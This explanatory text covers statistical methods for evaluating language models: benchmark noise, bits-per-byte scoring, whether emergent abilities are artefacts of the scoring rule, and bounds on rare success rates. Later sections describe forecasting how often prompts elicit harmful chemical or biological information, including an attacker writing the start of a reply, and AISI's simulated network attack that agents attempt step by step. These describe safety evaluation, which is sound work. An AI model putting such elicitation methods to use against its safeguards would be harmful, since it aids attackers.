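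The reliability of a noise estimate also depends on the number of checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues estimated a 7B model's noise from five checkpoints, the estimate came within 20% of the one from all 30 checkpoints less than half the time on most benchmarks. With 20 checkpoints, it was that close at least 95% of the time on most benchmarks, partly because the 20 checkpoints overlap with the full 30.

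They then used the models from *DataDecide* to test whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts decision accuracy, which is the share of the 300 pairs of datasets that the small models rank in the same order as the models with a billion parameters. Random guessing would score 50%. Across benchmarks, the ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors.

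That correlation may be slightly too high. It corresponds to an R² of 0.626, but the paper's appendix gives 0.569 for the same measure. Heineman and colleagues also tried more than 20 definitions of signal and kept the one that best predicted decision accuracy. The choice made little difference, since using the standard deviation between models instead of the full range gave an R² of 0.566.

In a separate test, they predicted a 13B model's scores from those of smaller models using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance to model size and training data. Prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks with more checkpoint noise in the 13B model (correlation 0.65).

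A signal-to-noise ratio that is good at one model size may not be good at another. For HellaSwag, in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a scene, the ratio fell from 39.8 at 1.5 billion parameters to 8.2 at 32 billion, as models became harder to separate. For a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.9 to 4.3, because the smallest models could solve very few of them. Evaluators should measure the ratio on models close in ability to the ones they want to compare.

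### Reducing the noise

Averaging a model's last few checkpoints reduces noise with little extra compute. In Heineman and colleagues' tests, it raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3% and reduced scaling-law error on 20 of the 30. It can't remove differences that persist through a whole training run.

Adding questions helps only up to a point, because it doesn't remove noise that affects many questions at once. On some benchmarks, the gains became small after about 1,000 questions. A set of 300 questions from ARC Easy had less checkpoint noise than a machine-written benchmark with more than 30,000 questions.

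Removing noisy parts of a benchmark can also help. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This evidence is weak, since chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven subjects.

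Madaan and colleagues had less success selecting individual questions. Questions that separated weak models well often failed to separate strong ones. Published subsets of 100 questions, designed to make testing cheaper, also varied more between seeds. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 points on the full benchmark to 2.06 on the subset. An evaluator who selects questions or subjects should check the selection on models that weren't used to make it.

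### Bits per byte

Heineman and colleagues also tested bits per byte, a graded score that works for both multiple-choice questions and written answers. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. If a model gives the correct answer "133" a probability of 0.504, its score is 0.99 bits divided by three bytes, or 0.33 bits per byte. Lower scores are better, and the model doesn't have to write an answer to be scored.

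The table compares the usual score with bits per byte. The signal-to-noise ratios are for models with about a billion parameters. The decisions use 150M models to rank the larger models, and the last column gives the relative error in predicting a 13B model's results.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Scaling-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% | 39% → 6% |
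| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% | 24% → 1% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51% → 90% | 12% → 2% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 → 44.8 | 83% → 95% | 10% → 2% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74% → 95% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% | 8% → 28% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 → 41.9 | 69% → 66% | 4% → 6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 3.6 → 2.5 | 65% → 55% | 67% → 13% |

Heineman and colleagues report that scoring with bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks and reduced scaling-law error on 73%. The gains were largest on mathematics and programming, where small models fail almost every task. A model that never completes a working program can still assign a higher probability to a correct one as it improves.

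The exceptions show why the procedure's last step is necessary. On CommonsenseQA, the signal-to-noise ratio rose nearly eightfold, but decision accuracy fell slightly. Decision accuracy on HellaSwag rose by 21 percentage points, even though the ratio barely changed.

Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same score for the small and large models. The 95% on MBPP therefore means that bits per byte in small models predicted bits per byte in larger ones, not which larger model would write more working programs. An evaluator who cares about working programs should rely on the lower figure of about 80% from *DataDecide*, because its target was the larger model's accuracy.

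The scaling-law errors have a similar problem, since each is a percentage of a different quantity. A 5% error in accuracy and a 5% error in bits per byte may not matter equally in practice. Relative errors also become very large when the true score is near zero, which exaggerates the advantage of bits per byte on tests that models nearly always fail.

The gains in the table may not carry over to reasoning models, because these experiments used only base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions or reason at length before answering. A reasoning model may give a reference answer a low probability immediately after the question and a high probability after working through the problem. The score would then depend on the reasoning the model writes in that attempt, so an evaluator would need to sample several attempts and measure how much their scores vary.

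### A precise measure of the wrong thing

A score can have a high signal-to-noise ratio without measuring the capability. For example, the average length of a model's answers may hardly vary between runs and may separate two models perfectly, but it doesn't show which model is better at mathematics.

Bits per byte carries a milder form of this risk, because it rewards a model for predicting one reference answer. Suppose a reference program is 100 bytes long. Model A assigns it a probability equivalent to 40 bits and model B one equivalent to 60 bits, so A scores better, at 0.4 bits per byte against 0.6. Model B may still write more working programs, in a style different from the reference. The score also depends partly on how well a model predicts phrasing, punctuation and layout, which it can learn without learning to solve the problem.

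Ranum and colleagues tested for this problem by hiding parts of the signer in the input videos. On the German benchmark, three of six translation systems kept at least 80% of their BLEU-4 scores with the signer's hands hidden. Five of the systems still averaged 7.3 points with both the hands and face hidden. No system scored above 1.2 points when random noise replaced the visual input. The six systems differed by only 2.5 points under normal conditions, so a system could easily score higher by writing more typical German rather than by understanding more signs. About 37% of the BLEU-4 score came from function words such as prepositions, which are rare in the written labels for the signs.

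In this case, the score with the higher signal-to-noise ratio also measured meaning better. Ranum and colleagues compared the scores of true paraphrases with those of sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. The question-answering score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.61 for BLEU-4. On the German benchmark, the one system trained on labelled signs led by 9.3 points on the question-answering score but came second on BLEU-4.

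The question-answering score still reflects more than how well a system understands signs. With the hands hidden, systems kept 64% to 80% of their score on the German benchmark, but only 4% to 16% on a Chinese one. The German sentences may be easier to guess from partial information, which would be a problem with the benchmark rather than the scoring method.

An evaluator can run a similar check on bits per byte by removing the question and scoring the reference solution alone. If model A beats model B by 0.20 bits per byte with the question and by 0.18 without it, most of A's advantage comes from predicting how solutions usually read. If the advantage disappears without the question, A's predictions improve more when the question is included, which is much stronger evidence of mathematical ability.

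## Judge whether a sudden jump comes from the score

A benchmark score may stay near chance over several model sizes and then rise steeply. The models may have changed suddenly, or the scoring rule may have hidden gradual progress. Researchers have argued since 2022 about such cases, which they call emergent abilities.

### The claim of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of score against size, performance stays close to random guessing up to some point and then climbs well above it. They concluded that nobody could foresee such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. Their examples include these, with training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP):

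| Task | First model clearly above chance | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (word meanings) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

They also sorted 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, by hand and listed 67 as emergent. Two of the researchers had to agree on each task because "near-random" is a matter of judgement. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), points to a longer list of 137 abilities from many sources.

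The claim matters for safety testing because, if dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, a reassuring result on one model is weak evidence that the next, larger one is safe.

### How exact match can hide steady progress

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring rule could produce these curves from smooth improvement. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the loss per token on a task falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative.
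2. This loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so p = e^(−loss) also rises smoothly.
3. Exact match on an answer of L tokens requires every token to be right. If errors are independent, its expected value is p^L.
4. The edit distance is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is about L(1 − p).

For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores look like this:

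| p | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 removes four errors per answer, and so does raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. But the exact-match rate is only about one in a thousand when p is 0.5, and rises to about one in three when p is 0.9.

Exact match still rises with every increase in p, so the curve starts flat partly because the test is too small to detect the early gains. A model with an exact-match rate of 0.001 scores zero on 82% of 200-question tests. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often test few large models. On MMLU, for instance, Wei and colleagues had no Gopher model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 43-fold gap in training compute. A steep line across that gap can't show whether accuracy rises suddenly or gradually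 between those sizes.

The formula also limits how sudden a jump exact match can create by itself. Since p^L equals e^(−L × loss), going from 10% to 90% requires the loss to fall 22-fold, whatever the answer's length. If α is −0.5, that takes about 480 times as many parameters. Longer answers move the rise to models larger by a factor of L^(1/|α|), but don't make it steeper on a logarithmic size axis. If exact match climbs from 10% to 90% within a tenfold increase in size, the loss on that task must have fallen unusually fast, even if it fell smoothly.

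Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, derive a similar shift for answers with several required fields. They also tested a panel of recent language models on a task with several fields. Exact match stayed near zero until a single system succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly. The result fits the theory, but one success among different systems is weak evidence about how any one family of models improves with size.

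Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is the weakest assumption in the derivation. Suppose p averages 0.9, with 1.0 on half the questions and 0.8 on the rest. Exact match is then 55% instead of 35%, because the errors fall in fewer answers.

### Three tests of the explanation

The first test used four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues asked them to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. When the researchers re-scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily. They then generated more questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

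This supports the explanation for arithmetic, but four models are too few to show that a curve is smooth. Beating chance also shows little, since a random four-digit guess is right about once in 9,000 attempts. The paper doesn't report how many questions were added, so readers can't judge how precisely it measured the smallest models. Edit distance can improve for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. A model that replaces a rambling ten-token reply with a random five-digit number cuts its edit distance from about 10 to at most about 4.5.

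The second test used published BIG-Bench results. If the scoring rule causes the jumps, they should cluster under particular rules. To find possible jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the range of a model family's scores by the typical step from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared step). Scores of 2%, 12%, 22%, 32% and 42% give 4, while scores of 2%, 3%, 2%, 3% and 43% give 41. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules had high values. The emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand appeared under four rules. Two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade (the usual right-or-wrong score for ranked options), accounted for over 92% of the cases.

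"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used the Brier score to re-score the outputs of Google's LaMDA models on tasks that showed a jump under multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. The average error of small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead measured the share of photographs with an error below a fixed limit, that share rose sharply at a certain network size. They also gave networks that classify handwritten characters or digits credit only for classifying a whole set of images correctly, which produced similar curves. These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create an apparent jump, but they can't establish how many of the reported jumps in language models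 arose that way.

### What the 92% shows

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules in the first place. Schaeffer and colleagues don't report that share, and the conclusion depends heavily on it:

| Share of all tasks using the two rules | How much likelier a jump is under them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 times |
| 80% | 2.9 times |
| 92% | no likelier |

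Many scoring rules have no emergent cases, but this is also weak evidence if each rule applies to only a few tasks. About a third of the tasks that Wei and colleagues sorted were emergent, so even if the scoring rule made no difference, a rule used on a single task would have no emergent case about two thirds of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer part of this objection by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, so the same outputs could have shown a jump under other rules. But task designers choose scoring rules to suit their tasks. Exact match is common for arithmetic and puzzles, where progress may be more abrupt for reasons unrelated to scoring. Re-scoring is better evidence because it holds both the task and the outputs fixed.

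Some apparent jumps may be noise that researchers noticed because they looked at so many curves. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate about a million combinations of task, score and model family, although the numbers they give (220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 families) multiply to only 88,000. If noise made one flat curve in a thousand look like a jump, even 88,000 flat curves would produce 88 false jumps.

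### Jumps that remain under graded scores

People in this dispute mix up three questions that can have different answers: whether a curve is sharp, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether the mechanism inside the model changed. For example, a curve of p¹⁰ can look sharp even though p rises smoothly and anyone who knows p can predict the curve.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the first of these issues in 2022. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they plotted the loss on the correct answer beside the usual score. In all six, the loss improved at model sizes where the usual score was still near chance, which supports the later criticism. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the size where the usual score began to rise sharply. On three written-answer tasks, they also found jumps under scores that give partial credit, such as BLEU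 and ROUGE.

A score that gives partial credit can still be nonlinear in per-token accuracy and produce a steep curve. BLEU, for example, rewards matching phrases, which requires several consecutive tokens to be right. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that one version of ROUGE dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

Conversely, a graded score can improve smoothly without any gain in ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, illustrate this with the Brier score, where lower is better. On four-option questions whose answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that always assigns a probability of 1 to A has an average score of 1.5. A model that always assigns 0.25 to each option scores 0.75, which is much better, although neither model can tell a right answer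 from a wrong one.

Du and colleagues applied this to the LaMDA results by calculating what uniform guessing would score on the four tasks, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each Brier score by the number of options. Only the largest model did better than guessing. Much of the smooth improvement was therefore a move from confident errors towards guessing. Wei and colleagues had seen something similar on three multiple-choice tasks, where larger models gave less extreme probabilities and the probabilities of the right and wrong options separated only at the size where accuracy rose. These results suggest that the smaller models lacked the ability, but they don't mean that the curve is sharp, because a smooth curve can also cross the guessing level.

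Du and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence that some thresholds remain when the score changes. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 datasets. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each next token of its training text, rather than against model size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, for all three model sizes.

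Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only to 0.75, the score for uniform guessing. Performance then rose gradually above chance as the loss fell further, so the curves bend at the threshold rather than jump.

They didn't try graded scores on GSM8K, so exact match could still explain the flat start there. Across checkpoints, the rank correlation between GSM8K accuracy and loss was −0.975, about as strong as on the datasets with steady progress, but the linear correlation was weaker (−0.874). A score that rises steadily along a curve would give this pattern, but so might a real threshold if most checkpoints were already past it.

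Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch, and its MMLU score in the lettered format jumped after about 800 billion tokens, under both accuracy and the graded score. The model did better with letters than with completions only after the jump. Their 7B models beat chance on completions while still guessing among the letters, so the larger model may have suddenly learned to connect its knowledge with a letter, rather than acquired the knowledge itself. Re-scoring can't separate these possibilities, because the completion format requires new outputs. This was a single training run, so the timing of the jump could vary with the seed.

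### Whether anyone could have predicted the jump

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another score but argues that they can still matter. If someone asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use to the person asking. Partial credit is also of little use in a ten-step task where one mistake ruins the result. Improving each step from 90% to 99% raises the share of completed tasks from 35% to 90%, which is a large practical change even if the individual steps improved smoothly.

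Wei considers a smooth substitute important if it helps predict the score people care about. An evaluator would extend the substitute's trend to a larger model, then convert the result into exact match. Wei found no substantial evidence at the time that this worked. Loss on the correct answer had improved in small models, but he and his colleagues couldn't use it to predict where accuracy would start to rise sharply. The 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues helps explain why this is difficult for multiple-choice tests, where accuracy also depends on the wrong options.

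Performance on the Word in Context test was hard to predict. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model did no better than chance in the one-shot setting. They suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be responsible, and recommended trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance while still reading in one direction, after its developers scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

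Wei also points to curves that fall over several model sizes before rising, and doubts that another score would make them smooth. A strictly monotone rescaling of the final scores cannot remove such a dip, but changing how each item is scored sometimes can, for example if accuracy fell only because wrong options gained probability faster than the right one.

Du and colleagues' threshold makes sudden jumps partly predictable. Once researchers know that a score rises above chance when loss falls to 2.2, they can use scaling laws to estimate which future model will reach that loss. But they can only locate the threshold after some model has crossed it. The threshold value also depends on the training text and how the model divides text into tokens, so it doesn't apply directly to another developer's models.

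### Whether the mechanism inside the model changed

Neither a sharp score curve nor a smooth one shows whether the model learned suddenly or gradually. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each contributing equally to its average loss, and it learns every skill suddenly but at a different time. Each breakthrough lowers the average by at most a thousandth of the total possible improvement, so the curve looks smooth. The smooth loss that Schaeffer and colleagues start from could therefore still consist of many abrupt changes.

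*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a method of looking for such breakthroughs. It tracks the loss on each example separately and groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. It then splits each loss change by the direction in which training moved the model's weights, because one example may benefit from several breakthroughs that its total loss would blend together. This split may also help researchers find where in the weights a change took place.

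Chance differences between training runs can cause the opposite error, in which a jump seems to come from model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition with different random seeds and tested them on longer problems. At many model sizes, the results formed a high group and a low group. Some series of models with the same seed improved smoothly with size, while others improved suddenly.

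An invented example shows how often this could mislead an evaluator. Suppose every run ends at either 10% or 90% accuracy, and the share of successful runs rises across five model sizes from 20% to 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%. Average accuracy then rises steadily from 26% to 74%, but an evaluator with one run per size would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one leap of 80 points, up or down. The average over seeds shows whether the odds of success improve smoothly with size, but it hides that each run either learned the task or didn't, so an evaluator needs to see both the average and the individual runs.

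Evidence about the mechanism has to come from inside the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding too much from the presence of information in a network. A small model may contain the information needed for an answer without using it, so finding that information before a jump doesn't prove that the mechanism used after the jump already existed.

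### A sequence of checks

The table describes an invented family of five models that answer questions with ten-digit numbers, under the assumptions that each digit is one token and errors are independent.

| Parameters | Accuracy per digit | Exact match | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30% | 0.0006% | 0.001 |
| 3 billion | 45% | 0.03% | 0.07 |
| 10 billion | 60% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
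| 30 billion | 75% | 5.6% | 11 |
| 100 billion | 90% | 35% | 70 |

An evaluator who sees only the last column might report a sudden ability at 100 billion parameters. Five checks would test that conclusion, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Re-score the same outputs.** Here, accuracy per digit rises by 15 points at every step, so the jump disappears. The evaluator should calculate what guessing would earn under the graded score, because progress towards that level may only reflect better formatting or less extreme probabilities. If the jump remains under several graded scores, a pass mark or exact match is unlikely to be the whole cause.

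2. **Add items at the floor.** With 20,000 questions instead of 200, the 3-billion model should get about 7 right and the 10-billion model about 120. Steady growth in these small numbers would support the p^L explanation. If a model still gets nothing right, the result only sets an upper limit on its success rate, and that limit depends on the number of attempts.

3. **Plot single items and seeds.** An average of 35% could mean that the model solves every question about a third of the time, or that it always solves a third of them. The second pattern would violate the assumptions behind p^L. Several training runs per size, if the evaluator can afford them, would show whether the largest model was merely a lucky one.

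4. **Change the horizontal scale.** Critics have blamed some jumps on logarithmic size axes, but Wei found that GPT-3's arithmetic jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible on a linear one. On an axis that runs to 175 billion, that interval takes up less than 4% of the width, so a linear scale makes the rise look steeper. Changing the variable can be more informative. PaLM's 62-billion model beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks that larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed, despite using less training compute. Size alone can't explain those results, and better training data is one possible reason. If models of different sizes follow a single curve when plotted against loss, as Du and colleagues found, the evaluator should look for a threshold in loss instead of size.

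5. **Forecast before looking.** Using only the first four models, the evaluator would predict 90% accuracy per digit for the fifth, and therefore about 70 correct answers out of 200, give or take 13. They should write this down before testing the model, because it is easy to find a formula that fits a jump afterwards. Suppose the model then gets 120 right. If its accuracy per digit is 95%, it improved faster than the trend. If that accuracy is still 90%, its errors are concentrated in fewer answers than the formula assumes, and the evaluator can read those answers to see which kinds of question it has mastered.

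## Look for a capability when almost every attempt fails

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task may be unable to do it, or may have been unlucky. A model that succeeds once in twenty attempts on average will fail ten in a row about 60% of the time. The difference matters most for dangerous capabilities, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can still do harm if people use it often enough.

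### What a score of zero rules out

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success, called pass@n, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Detecting a 1% success rate with 95% probability takes 299 attempts, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05, and detecting a 0.1% rate takes 2,995.

The same formula gives an upper bound on p after n failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

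| Attempts, all failed | Chance of this if the true rate is 1% | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 74% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | under 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

If the true rate were above the bound, more than 95% of such evaluations would produce at least one success. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand.

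The bound assumes independent attempts. With greedy decoding, a model usually writes the same answer every time, so an evaluator learns little more from 299 attempts than from one. The bound also holds only for the prompt, tools and computing budget used in the test. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) selected 354 mathematics problems that a small model had failed in all eight attempts, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt. Given eight new attempts with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the same model solved 76 of them. Some of those successes may have come from the new attempts rather than the higher limit. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable agents appear.

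Repeating a task is different from adding new tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its attempts at 10% of the tasks of some kind and never solves the rest. If an evaluator gives it ten tasks with 30 attempts each, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten is solvable and the evaluator sees no success. With 300 different tasks and one attempt at each, the chance of no success is about one in five million. Ten tasks with no successes therefore count as ten observations about tasks of this kind, however often the evaluator repeats them. The evaluator does need many attempts at a task to support a claim about that particular task. AISI describes evaluation data as nested, with repeated attempts inside questions and questions inside subject areas, and warns that analyses that ignore this can over- or underestimate a model's capabilities.

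A score of zero can also look like reliability. Some benchmarks test how well agents recover from a failure by checking whether independent runs agree on the best next action. If every action fails, they all tie at zero and the runs agree perfectly. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that two actions with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of winners and ties as two with rates of 20% and 10%. They recommend reporting the success rates and how often all the actions score zero.

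### Sample until the model succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures very low success rates directly, using a method called PassUntil. The method samples answers to a question until r of them pass, then estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of samples taken. The paper sets r to 1 or 2 and stops sampling after about 100,000 answers. Easy questions need few samples, so most of the computing power goes to the hard ones.

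The maximum-likelihood estimate r/K, the success rate that makes the observed result most probable, is too high on average. For a question with a true success rate of 1%, it averages 4.7% when r is 1 and 1.9% when r is 2, because lucky early successes make r/K very large. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this bias. The estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) avoids it if r is at least 2 and sampling doesn't reach the cap.

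Hu and colleagues used PassUntil to forecast a larger model's performance from smaller ones. If loss per token follows the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues assumed in 2023, a model with N parameters has a success rate of exp(−cN^−α), where c and α are positive constants, and log(−log(success rate)) is linear in log N. Hu and colleagues fitted this line to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and extended it to a model with 2.4 billion. One forecast used the average over all questions. The other fitted a separate curve for each question, and also used the loss on the correct answer for questions that the small models rarely solved.

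| Task | Actual success rate | Error, average over questions | Error, separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first model series | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19% |

The 0.05% error that the paper highlights is the best of these results and is partly luck, because estimates based on one or two successes per question have a much larger sampling error. The forecast also extends only to a model 1.6 times as large as the largest one in the fit. Still, errors of up to about 20% are small for success rates that a single attempt per question could barely detect.

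The method needs tasks on which guessing almost never succeeds. On a four-option question, guessing succeeds within a few samples, so a low K isn't evidence of capability. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues removed film titles that were common words from the Emoji Movie task. On three of eight further tasks, one or two of the smallest models had no measurable success rate even with 100,000 samples. More precise measurement made progress on the other five visible, but performance improved faster with model size than the formula predicts.

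### Read the probability of a known answer

If an evaluator has a correct answer and access to the model's token probabilities, one pass through the model gives the probability of that answer. A probability of one in a billion is as easy to measure this way as one in ten, but an answer that unlikely would take about a billion attempts to find by sampling.

The success rate is usually higher than the probability of the reference answer. Hu and colleagues explain that a task may have several correct solutions and that a model can write the same string with different tokens. Suppose a reference program has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it. The whole program has a probability of 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion, but the model may write a working program in 5% of attempts. The probability of one acceptable answer is therefore a lower bound on the success rate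 if the evaluator samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. This bound can fail in the many systems that never sample the least likely tokens.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) compares three measures of how likely a model is to give dangerous chemical or biological information. The probability of one specific harmful answer takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings. The probability of a key word, given the start of that answer, also takes little compute and is usually higher, but using it means assuming that an attacker can write the start of the model's reply. Sampling many replies and checking them for the key word comes closest to measuring the risk but takes the most compute.

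### Extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts

Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether a behaviour that never appeared in a test would appear once people had sent the model many more prompts. They call the probability that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, and forecast the highest values in four steps:

1. Draw a sample of m prompts from the kind expected in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt.
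3. Take the ten highest values, and fit a straight line between −log(−log p) and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one prompt in 100,000.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On this line, the exponent shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast elicitation probability is about 0.2% (10⁻²·⁷) for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% (10⁻¹·⁸) for the worst in 100,000.

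In tests that used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the value for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed values instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

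In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the method correctly predicted in three quarters of cases whether at least one prompt would have an elicitation probability above 50%. That version needs enough successes to fit a line. If every sampled reply is harmless, all the estimates are zero and the method has nothing to extrapolate, whereas token probabilities still provide usable values.

All these forecasts assume the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Attackers who learn from their failures will break that assumption. Jones and colleagues checked the method only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, far short of the billions of queries popular models receive.

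### Count the steps an agent completes

Sampling 100,000 attempts is impractical when each attempt takes an agent hours. Evaluators of such tasks often record how far the agent got.

AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 over 10 attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

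The three completions are strong evidence that Mythos Preview can carry out the whole chain, but weak evidence that it does so more often than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, which is compatible with a completion rate of up to 26%. If the two models were equally likely to finish, and three of the 20 attempts succeeded, all three would be Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time.

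The step counts show a difference even though Opus 4.6 never finished, but much of this difference comes from Mythos Preview's three completed runs. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took in all. Its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average for Opus 4.6. A graph of average steps would look much the same if Mythos Preview had reached step 22 every time and never finished.

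An average of 16 steps is also compatible with very different completion rates. An agent that always gets stuck after step 16 never finishes. An agent that fails at the first step in half of its attempts and completes the rest has the same average but a completion rate of 50%. If each step has the same chance of success and any failure ends the attempt, an average of 16 implies a completion rate of about 22%. AISI's graph helps to distinguish these cases because it shows the range across attempts as well as the average. The 320 steps in ten attempts are not 320 independent observations, because an early failure can prevent an agent from trying many later steps.

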